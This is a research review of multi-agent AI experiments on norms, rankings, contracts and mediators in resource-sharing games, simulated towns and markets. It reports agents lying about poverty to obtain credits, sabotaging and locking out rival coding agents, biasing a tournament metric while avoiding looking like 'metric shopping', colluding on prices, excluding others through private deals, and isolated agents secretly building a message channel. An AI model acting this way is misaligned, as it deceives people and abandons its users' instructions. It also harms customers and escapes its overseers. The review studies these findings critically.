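*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reviews two experiments in which agents could punish each other. In one, by Vallinder and Hughes, agents could donate to one another and spend resources to punish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In the other, by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents could learn to punish those who didn't punish cheaters. But when the agents were told to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished whoever punished cheating. Punishment can therefore support harmful rules as well as useful ones.

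### Promises at a shared machine

In these games, the agents' only task is to manage the resource. Kumar and colleagues instead studied coding agents that had to write programs and negotiated only to get time on the machine. The researchers examined more than 1,500 trajectories, or records of agents' behaviour, from eight models, and used language models as judges to sort the behaviour into 21 categories.

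Rules and commitments counted as institutional only if the agents had devised them themselves and meant them to last. That excluded bidding and ordinary scheduling habits, such as letting the shortest job go first. The table shows how often some of these behaviours appeared during the first task, as a percentage of negotiation rounds.

| Model | Trading favours | Forming coalitions | Guarding a reputation | Making rules | Excluding others | Shortest job first |
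|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 2 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The first four, all recent large models, traded favours and formed coalitions. The others are older or smaller and relied almost entirely on familiar scheduling habits. GPT-5.6 Luna used more varied tactics when allowed to reason for longer, but it still formed no coalitions and traded no favours.

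Agents agreed to alternate turns for the rest of a task, and sometimes gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier deal. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". The set-up gave agents no incentive to keep their word, except that they would meet the same agents again.

Kumar and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 agents that could remember earlier rounds and tasks with agents whose memory lasted for only one round of negotiation. Coalitions, favours and concern for reputation all disappeared among the agents with short memories. This fits North's point about repeated dealings. It also suggests that the agents did more than repeat phrases about loyalty from their training data, since they could have done that without memory.

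When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the prevalence of making or citing rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. When bids were fixed, it fell from 48% to 37%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that agents turned to rules to avoid the burden of constant rebidding.

The favours and coalitions often gave way to bidding wars late in a run. The experiment's design may have contributed. After each task, agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't finished the job. No agent finished its first task, so even a good arrangement could look like a failure. Kumar and colleagues didn't establish whether the institutions improved anyone's results, or whether agents would punish a partner that broke a promise.

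### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more time and freedom. It ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, each with ten agents in the same roles. Every town started with the same constitution, which banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents could propose laws at the town hall, which needed 70% of the vote to pass. They died if they ran out of energy. The software didn't stop them from punching, stealing or setting fires, so responding to crimes was largely up to them.

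| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Votes and new constitutional articles | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 articles | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate voting; 12 articles | Rising throughout | 5 |
| A mixture of all four models | 3 | The most votes, with approval near 55%; 15 articles | 237 | 12 |
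| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | A few proposals; no articles | Frequent | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes; no articles | Few | 0 |

The Claude town comes closest to a stable government that agents ran for themselves. But the constitution's bans also appeared in every agent's instructions and in the descriptions of the tools for committing crimes. The absence of crime may therefore show that Claude follows instructions, and is weak evidence of whether the town could have kept order among agents that didn't. The number of new articles is also a weak sign of order, because Akkil and colleagues counted the laws agents passed but didn't measure whether anyone obeyed them. Agents cast 98% of their votes in favour, so the laws faced little opposition that could have tested them.

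The same town had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The constitution banned both deception and arson, but a false claim of poverty is much easier to hide than a fire. The town's perfect record on violence was therefore little evidence that its agents were honest.

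In the other towns, laws, peace and survival did not always go together. Agents in the Gemini town debated proposals, passed laws and all survived, but crime rose throughout the 15 days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but died, apparently because they didn't organise well enough to maintain their energy supply. They made proposals but never voted on any.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Crimes made up 0.4% of the three Grok agents' actions, compared with 4.6% when Grok agents were among themselves. Akkil and colleagues infer that agents adapt to the norms of those around them. This is plausible and fits the finding that strong models can restrain weaker ones in the fishing game, but the evidence comes from three agents in one town.

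### Stable rules that harm outsiders

Agents can also form rules that work well for them and badly for others. In three models, Kumar and colleagues found exclusionary coalitions in 2% to 6% of rounds, where an agent favoured its coalition partner over another agent with a similar claim to the machine. The excluded agent's owner lost time through a deal made largely in private messages. Since smaller models rarely form coalitions, people who use cheaper agents could lose out regularly. Kumar and colleagues also compare bid rotation, in which supposed rivals take turns winning an auction, with agents' standing agreements to alternate.

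Anthropic saw something similar among sellers. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

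Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The evidence for the second is weaker, because identical sellers in full competition would also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic doesn't say how high the matching prices were. An older experiment with simpler programs provides some of the missing evidence. Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 study Anagnou and Salge describe, let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, so customers paid more, and they answered any undercutting with a temporary price war. They were enforcing a pricing rule that nobody had designed.

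### Where the agents' goals come from

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether arrangements like these are really norms. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. It must depend on agents' present or past ability to reward or punish each other. And different groups must be able to end up with different rules under similar conditions. The naming game passes all three in small groups, though it passes the third only weakly because some names win so often. In very large groups it fails the third because the same name wins every time, which makes the convention closer to a built-in outcome than to a choice the group made.

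Their main criticism is that experimenters usually supply both the goals and the payoffs. In the naming game, agents learned that matching earned points and that they should maximise their points. Existing theory predicts a convention under those conditions. The experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but not that they would sustain one otherwise.

Some experiments give agents even more built-in help in forming norms. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave agents in a simulated town separate software modules for creating, spreading and following norms. Some agents also began with the aim of converting the others. The researchers report that norms emerged in every run, and that even a smoker came to accept a ban on smoking indoors.

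The criticism applies less to the coding agents. They had goals and deadlines, but they earned no points for keeping promises, and their instructions were to rely mainly on bids. Their interest in reputation more likely came from training. Anagnou and Salge call such tendencies "emulated stakes", meaning that a model acts as if something matters to it because it mattered to the people whose writing it learned from.

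If AI agents respond to disapproval as though they had something to lose, disapproval could support norms among them much as it does among people. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing colleagues argue for the other side. Models gave in more often when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this pattern. It is not yet known how far models will conform when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may apologise when sanctioned and then carry on as before, so experiments have to measure what agents do afterwards.

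Events outside the laboratory avoid the problem of supplied payoffs. Kumar and colleagues mention an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Nobody had set up the situation to see whether norms would form, but it is hard to establish afterwards when such conventions began or what kept them going.

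Another weakness is the small number of runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game up to 40 times per model, but long simulations cost far more to run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each. Even a few consistent repeats could be luck, because a kind of town that survives half the time will survive four times in a row about 6% of the time. The ten agents in a town aren't ten independent tests either, since they influence each other and most towns used a single model. A single run also can't pass Anagnou and Salge's third test, because it doesn't show whether the same agents could have ended up with different rules.

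## Do stable hierarchies form among AI agents?

A ranking is most useful to agents that would otherwise fight over something only one of them can have. Biologists study such fights with the Hawk-Dove game. Two players want the same prize, and each chooses to fight for it (Hawk) or to back down if the other fights (Dove). Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and losing a fight subtracts 6. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average. Two Doves share the prize.

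| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Hawk** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **A plays Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If nothing distinguishes the players, neither can tell whether the other will fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that evolution is likely to produce a mixture of Hawk and Dove in this case. According to *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, the stable chance of playing Hawk is the prize divided by the cost, here 4/6, or two-thirds. A Hawk then averages 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 4 = 0.67, and a Dove averages 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, so neither player gains by switching. On average, fighting destroys two-thirds of the prize's value.

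Now suppose both players recognise that A outranks B. A plays Hawk and gets 4, B plays Dove and gets 0, and the average payoff rises to 2. Neither gains by switching, since B would get −1 by playing Hawk and A would get only 2 by playing Dove. The ranking is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it needn't reflect strength. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes a model of equally able animals in which one stable outcome ranks the loser of an earlier fight above the winner.

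B would nevertheless do better without ranks, averaging 0.67. In larger groups, few agents are worse off with ranks. If six ranked agents meet in random pairs, their average payoffs are 4, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0, so five of the six do better than they would without ranks.

The lowest-ranked agent may do better by fighting than by yielding. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that animals will not evolve to respect a difference that always makes them the loser, if winning contests matters a lot for reproduction. The payoff of 0 for yielding leaves out the harm to an agent of never getting the prize. If an agent that never uses a shared machine fails its task, and this lowers its payoff by the equivalent of 2 per contest, then yielding is worth −2 and fighting is the better choice.

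Agents can avoid fights without the same one always losing. Under the "Bourgeois" strategy in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, a player fights if it owns the resource and yields if the other player does. If each player owns it half the time, both get an average payoff of 2. Taking turns at a shared machine would have the same effect.

Agents can establish a ranking by fighting, by agreeing on one, or by having one assigned to them. Fighting has produced the most stable rankings so far, but mostly in simple simulations whose agents couldn't leave. Among agents built on language models, agreement has worked better than fighting, although it has mainly produced temporary leaders and one-off settlements. Assigned ranks can influence equally capable agents, but they have done little to improve how groups work.

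### Ranks won by force

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 groups of six small neural networks on a game much like Hawk-Dove. When one agent played Hawk and the other played Dove, the first gained 5 points and the second lost 2. Two Doves got nothing, and two Hawks lost 10 points each. The agents met in random pairs and knew only which opponent they were facing. Each agent learned separately and only from games within its group.

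The groups settled on 248 different hierarchies. Which agents ranked highest was arbitrary, but each group held firmly to its own order. All but 17 of the 248 were simple pecking orders, without cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, only about 2% of groups would have had a simple order. An agent's experience with one opponent must therefore have affected how it treated others. Animals often show something similar. *Game theory in biology* describes "winner effects", in which an animal that wins one contest becomes more likely to win against opponents it has never met.

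The agents enforced these ranks themselves. A subordinate that challenged a dominant agent usually lost 10 instead of 2, because the dominant agent kept playing Hawk. The ranking could also pass to new members. When Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, a median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with each other matched those in the original group, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

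The rankings depended on agents recognising their opponents and learning slowly. The more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random one, the weaker the dominance relationships became. In preliminary tests with faster learning, agents kept a rank for a while and then moved to a different one.

Language-model agents that can't identify each other have also failed to form a useful order. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a scarce resource. They knew the capacity and recent demand but couldn't communicate. Some had personalities, such as "cautious" or "contrarian", written into their instructions.

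About 27% of the agents behaved aggressively, 25% conservatively and 48% opportunistically. Demand still exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, so any emerging hierarchy in which conservative agents yielded to aggressive ones didn't prevent frequent overload. Both did much worse than agents choosing at random with the right probability, which would have overloaded the system in only 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. The comparison between large and small models wasn't fully controlled.

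Force also works less well when agents can avoid a bully. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of agents that could follow a convention about whether the host or the visitor takes the prize. Higher-ranked agents got a guaranteed payoff from fighting lower-ranked ones, while an agent that yielded to a Hawk got 0.4. Once the stronger agent's payoff from fighting reached 0.4, it could never get more by yielding, so the top-ranked agents stopped following the convention. In groups of twenty whose members met at random, the convention collapsed when this payoff reached about 0.7. The top half of the group then always fought and the bottom half always yielded.

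When agents could choose whom to visit, they avoided the bullies, and most of the group kept the convention. Foley and colleagues then made an agent's strength depend on its accumulated earnings. Agents that cooperated well became popular and therefore strong, then turned aggressive, lost their partners and became weak again, so no agent stayed dominant permanently. A bully is more secure among agents that all need the same machine, because the others can't go elsewhere.

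An early advantage may not last even without partner choice. In the model in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026), abler agents are more likely to lead when three forage together. Offspring inherit their parents' ability with random changes. Differences in ability in the first generation mainly affected how the hierarchy began. The hierarchy lasted reliably only if the random changes were large enough to keep creating new differences. Similarly, a larger starting budget won Kumar and colleagues' coding agents machine time early on but not late.

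How researchers define a hierarchy also affects whether they find one. For each agent, *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures how strongly the other agents' actions depend on its state, then subtracts how strongly its actions depend on their states. The agent with the higher score counts as the leader. The test requires no minimum difference between scores, so it can find a leader in almost any group, whether or not that leader's position is stable.

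### Submitting to a ruler

Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving up their freedom to a sovereign. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents running GPT-3.5 would do the same. Nine agents each started with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, donate or rob. An agent being robbed could resist or submit, and one that submitted was supposed to receive protection from then on.

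In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before the agents had a common ruler to 3.7% afterwards, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%. Submission depended on agents remembering their defeats. When they could remember only one day, they took much longer to submit to a common ruler or never did.

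Much of this stability came from the simulation's rules. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its own subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Subordinates also couldn't resist by refusing a superior's demands. The experiment suggests that language models will submit to a stronger agent after losing enough fights, but it can't show whether they would stay loyal if they could leave.

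### A fight over one server

Anthropic has since tested newer agents in a conflict where no built-in rule made any of them submit. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language, so their tasks were incompatible. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic let the agents work for four hours in each episode and ran 120 episodes per model.

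Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up.
- **Truce.** All three agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled.** The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

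Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, reached a truce in 98% of episodes. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in.

Some truces came only after one agent had won. In several runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, an agent locked out its rivals and later reversed the lockout. In the Hawk-Dove game, an agent that had won would have no reason to give up its position. Anthropic suspects that a model's success depends partly on whether it considers how the others see the situation, and notes that more capable models can also use force more quickly. The agents in each episode were copies of one model, so the 98% figure may not hold when Mythos 5 meets a less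 conciliatory opponent.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the codebase. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust expected to do well. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result.

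The tournament gave the agents a clear way to end the conflict, and the losers accepted the outcome even though they had to abandon the instructions of their own users, who had no part in the agreement. An agent that helps choose the test can also bias the result, so a contest that seems to rank agents by merit may partly rank them by negotiating skill. The experiment doesn't show whether the losers would have deferred to the Rust agent in a later dispute.

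### Leaders chosen by vote

An election lets agents pick a leader without fighting and replace one that does badly. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to Piatti and colleagues' shared-resource game. In groups of eight, four candidates proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner's policy guided everyone for one cycle, but each agent still chose its catch in private. After the harvest, only the leader saw what everyone had taken, and it could report this truthfully or not.

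Across all the models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader, on average. But that average combines very different leaders. These are the results for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful, in games of up to six cycles:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
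|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected each cycle | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, cooperative | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, self-interested | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A permanent cooperative leader did better than elections on every measure, while a permanent competitive leader ruined the group almost at once. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows which kind of leader the group will get. Cooperative and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. However, self-interested candidates did better among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, particularly when their instructions allowed deception.

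The improvement may not come entirely from having a leader. The researchers gave every candidate a personality, and even the losing candidates harvested. Altruistic ones sometimes took very little, which left more for everyone else and helps explain why the shares were less equal. Groups without leaders contained only neutral agents and had no agreed policy. A fairer test would give these groups the same mixture of personalities and a shared plan, but no leader.

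### Leaders appointed from outside

The simplest way to create a hierarchy is to tell the agents who is in charge. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) asked pairs of agents to rate the sentiment of film reviews, then showed each agent the other's rating and let it revise its own. When both agents ran the same model, the one titled "senior expert and team leader" moved towards its partner's rating in 24% of trials, while its partner, titled "junior trainee", did so in 59%.

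Titles had less influence on a weaker model paired with a stronger one. The weaker model deferred in about 78% of trials whatever its title. The stronger model deferred less often when it had the senior title, in only 37% of trials. When the weaker model had the senior title, both deferred about 75% of the time and the hierarchy disappeared. The agents had nothing to gain by refusing to defer, so this was an easier test than sharing a machine, where yielding can mean missing a deadline.

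In a larger project, Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. It told some groups that one agent was chief executive and that the others should take assignments from it. It gave other groups set roles or simply told them to form teams. These instructions made little difference. The games were bad in all three versions, so the task may have been too hard to show what a leader could contribute. The choice of model mattered more. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left much of their work unmerged, while those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by staying out of each other's files.

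On tasks that agents could do well, a central coordinator worked better than no coordination but worse than having agents take turns in a fixed order. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared several ways of organising agents and had another language model score their work. In one, a coordinator assigned every agent's role. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or sat out. In a third, all agents chose at the same time.

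In a pilot with eight agents, groups that worked in order scored 0.724, groups with a coordinator scored 0.640, and groups whose agents chose simultaneously, often duplicating each other's roles, scored 0.503. In larger tests with 16 agents, working in order beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% with all three models tested. Agents also formed shallow hierarchies without being told to, and these grew from one level to two as groups got larger. But the agents all shared one goal, so the study measured how efficient each arrangement was, not whether an agent would accept a low rank that hurt its own interests.

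Dochkina found that letting agents organise themselves instead of giving them fixed roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. GLM-5 still did 12% better when its agents worked in order than when a coordinator directed them. Weaker agents may therefore need more structure, but not necessarily a coordinator.

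## Which binding mechanisms make AI agents cooperate?

The elected leaders in the fishing game could not hold agents to a policy, but contracts and mediators can. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, made the first comparison of several such mechanisms using the same models and games. They chose four social dilemmas:

- In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
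- In the Public Goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
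- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it and decides whether to share the returns.

Contracts and mediators were compared with two mechanisms that bind nobody, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same agents play each other again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, agents change partners every round and see the new partner's record. One version of the record shows only the partner's own recent games, while the other also shows those of the partner's earlier partners.

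### What theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can produce any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual cooperation when the equilibrium is mutual defection. Under mediation or contracts, a subgame-perfect equilibrium produces this outcome. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with a full enough history, if further rounds are sufficiently likely. For shorter histories, such as the three rounds that agents saw in the experiments, they prove the result only for ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out.

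The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the proof. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average, so a player earns 2 points a round by cooperating, or 10 in total. A player that defects immediately gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining four, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

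The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If all the other agents defect in every round and reject every contract, an agent gains nothing by cooperating or signing. Only an experiment can show which equilibrium real agents reach.

### What the agents did

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points. They ran each combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

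| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain | Share after selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time except in the Public Goods game. When agents cooperated under a mechanism, they mostly explained that cooperating was in their own interest.

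In the Trust Game, contracts achieved 78% of the possible gain, less than repetition (89%) and mediation (81%). The overall lead of contracts over mediation comes almost entirely from the Public Goods game, where contracts achieved 88% and mediation 47%. That game has three players, and a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates can be blocked by any one of them. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when they had a good mediator.

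### How agents wrote their own contracts

Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents somewhat more freedom than Christoffersen and colleagues, who had fixed the form of each contract and left one number open. Each agent proposed a contract that set a payment for every action. Whoever took the action would collect that amount from the others if it was positive, or pay it to them if it was negative. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, with ties broken at random, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it. They chose mediators in the same way, with each proposal specifying what the mediator should do for each possible number of delegating agents.

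Most contract proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other agents did. This was true of 81% of proposals in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in the Public Goods game. The Trust Game was harder because its two players have different roles. There, 83% of Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The vote made up for many of the bad proposals because the group needs only one good contract. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

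Contracts can raise the agents' combined payoff and still leave one of them with a poor result. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results varied so much between repeats that its low average could be due to chance, but owners would still have reason to check the contracts their agents sign.

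### Why the results were so unequal

The four mechanisms differ greatly in how much agents must predict about each other. Once a good contract is in force, an agent does best by cooperating and needn't predict anything. Under repetition, an agent has to expect the other player to return cooperation and punish defection. Under reputation, it has to expect this of strangers and judge from their records whether they deserve cooperation.

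Agents handled these records poorly. In the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except Gemini free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Defection can spread this way, because an agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it for that. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

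Groups with a fuller record did slightly worse, although such a record should help agents tell punishment from cheating. The difference is well within the variation between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents also tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds, which suggests that long records confused them.

Other ways of sharing reputations may work better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) in which gossip in ordinary language sustained cooperation among self-interested agents. But the gossip has to be accurate and suitably critical. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that language models often judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation in the long run.

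### Which models survive

The last column of the first table comes from replicator dynamics, a simple way to simulate selection. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less, much as owners might switch to whichever model serves them best.

Without a mechanism, selection removed the few agents that cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed agents that cheated or misused the mechanism, and cooperation became nearly universal. A model's success also depended on which other models were in the population. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-best model and ended as the second-worst.

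These results suggest that cooperation can survive competition between models if the rules are right. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. It didn't include any agents built to exploit the mechanism, which someone who wanted to cheat would try to build.

### A market under attack

Ng and Shen's market includes agents that try to do harm. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each make one of three goods and need the other two. Each can trade only with seven to nine neighbours. They lose a fifth of their stock each round, so they have to keep trading. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

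Ng and Shen ran this market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. Hostile traders that always cheated joined in three waves, bringing their number to 4 after round 50, 8 after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator for any trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
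| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Agents can file complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation worked best because it was safe, free and simple. If both agents delegated a trade, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Delegating took one action, and an agent gave up only the chance to cheat. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other trades and suggest that the option of mediation discouraged it.

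Contracts took much more work, because agents had to propose, review, sign and fulfil one for each trade. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with messages alone. Agents using contracts were already doing worse than those with messages alone in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile traders arrived, so much of the shortfall came from the contract procedure.

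The fixed penalty of 6 may also have been too low for larger trades, because an agent that cheats on three units can exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 9.

This is consistent with the success of contracts in *CoopEval*, where one contract covered the whole game and agents had to play whether or not they signed. In the market, honest agents could trade without a contract, and they remembered who had cheated them. They did fairly well even with messages alone, whereas the agents in *CoopEval* got almost nothing without a mechanism. A contract is most useful when agents have no other reason to trust each other and can agree on it easily.

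Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with agents that used a language model to plan their messages, and improved the attack over six versions. In the strongest version, attackers mentioned a real trade and added an uncheckable claim about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made attractive offers they never meant to honour. Honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less in rounds 51 to 100, and their total earnings fell by 13.3%, to 1,350. Although a mediator can guarantee a trade that two agents want to make, it can't restore the trust they need to propose one.

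Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", but their evidence is fairly weak. They ran each version once, and the first attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, so chance could account for much of the 13.3% loss. The market with messages alone also kept working under the simpler attack, and they tried the strongest attack only on mediation. Agents chose the mediator's rules at the start, before any attackers could vote on them. Agents were also told in their instructions that delegation was "your strongest tool against defection", which probably encouraged them to use it.

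### Changing only the rules of exchange

Rules can matter a great deal even when nobody can cheat. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed only the trading rules and kept the agents and their values, costs and goals the same. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The group could gain at most 120 (70 + 45 + 5), which required three trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs. Four models each played ten markets of five periods under every set of rules.

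| Rules of exchange | Share of the possible gain | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and software matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Some of these differences follow from the rules themselves. With random pairs, a good buyer may meet an expensive seller. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, the group would average only 84.4% of the maximum. The agents achieved about two-thirds of that, so they also missed many available trades. Agents have less to do in the sealed-price system, because each only names a price and the software does the matching.

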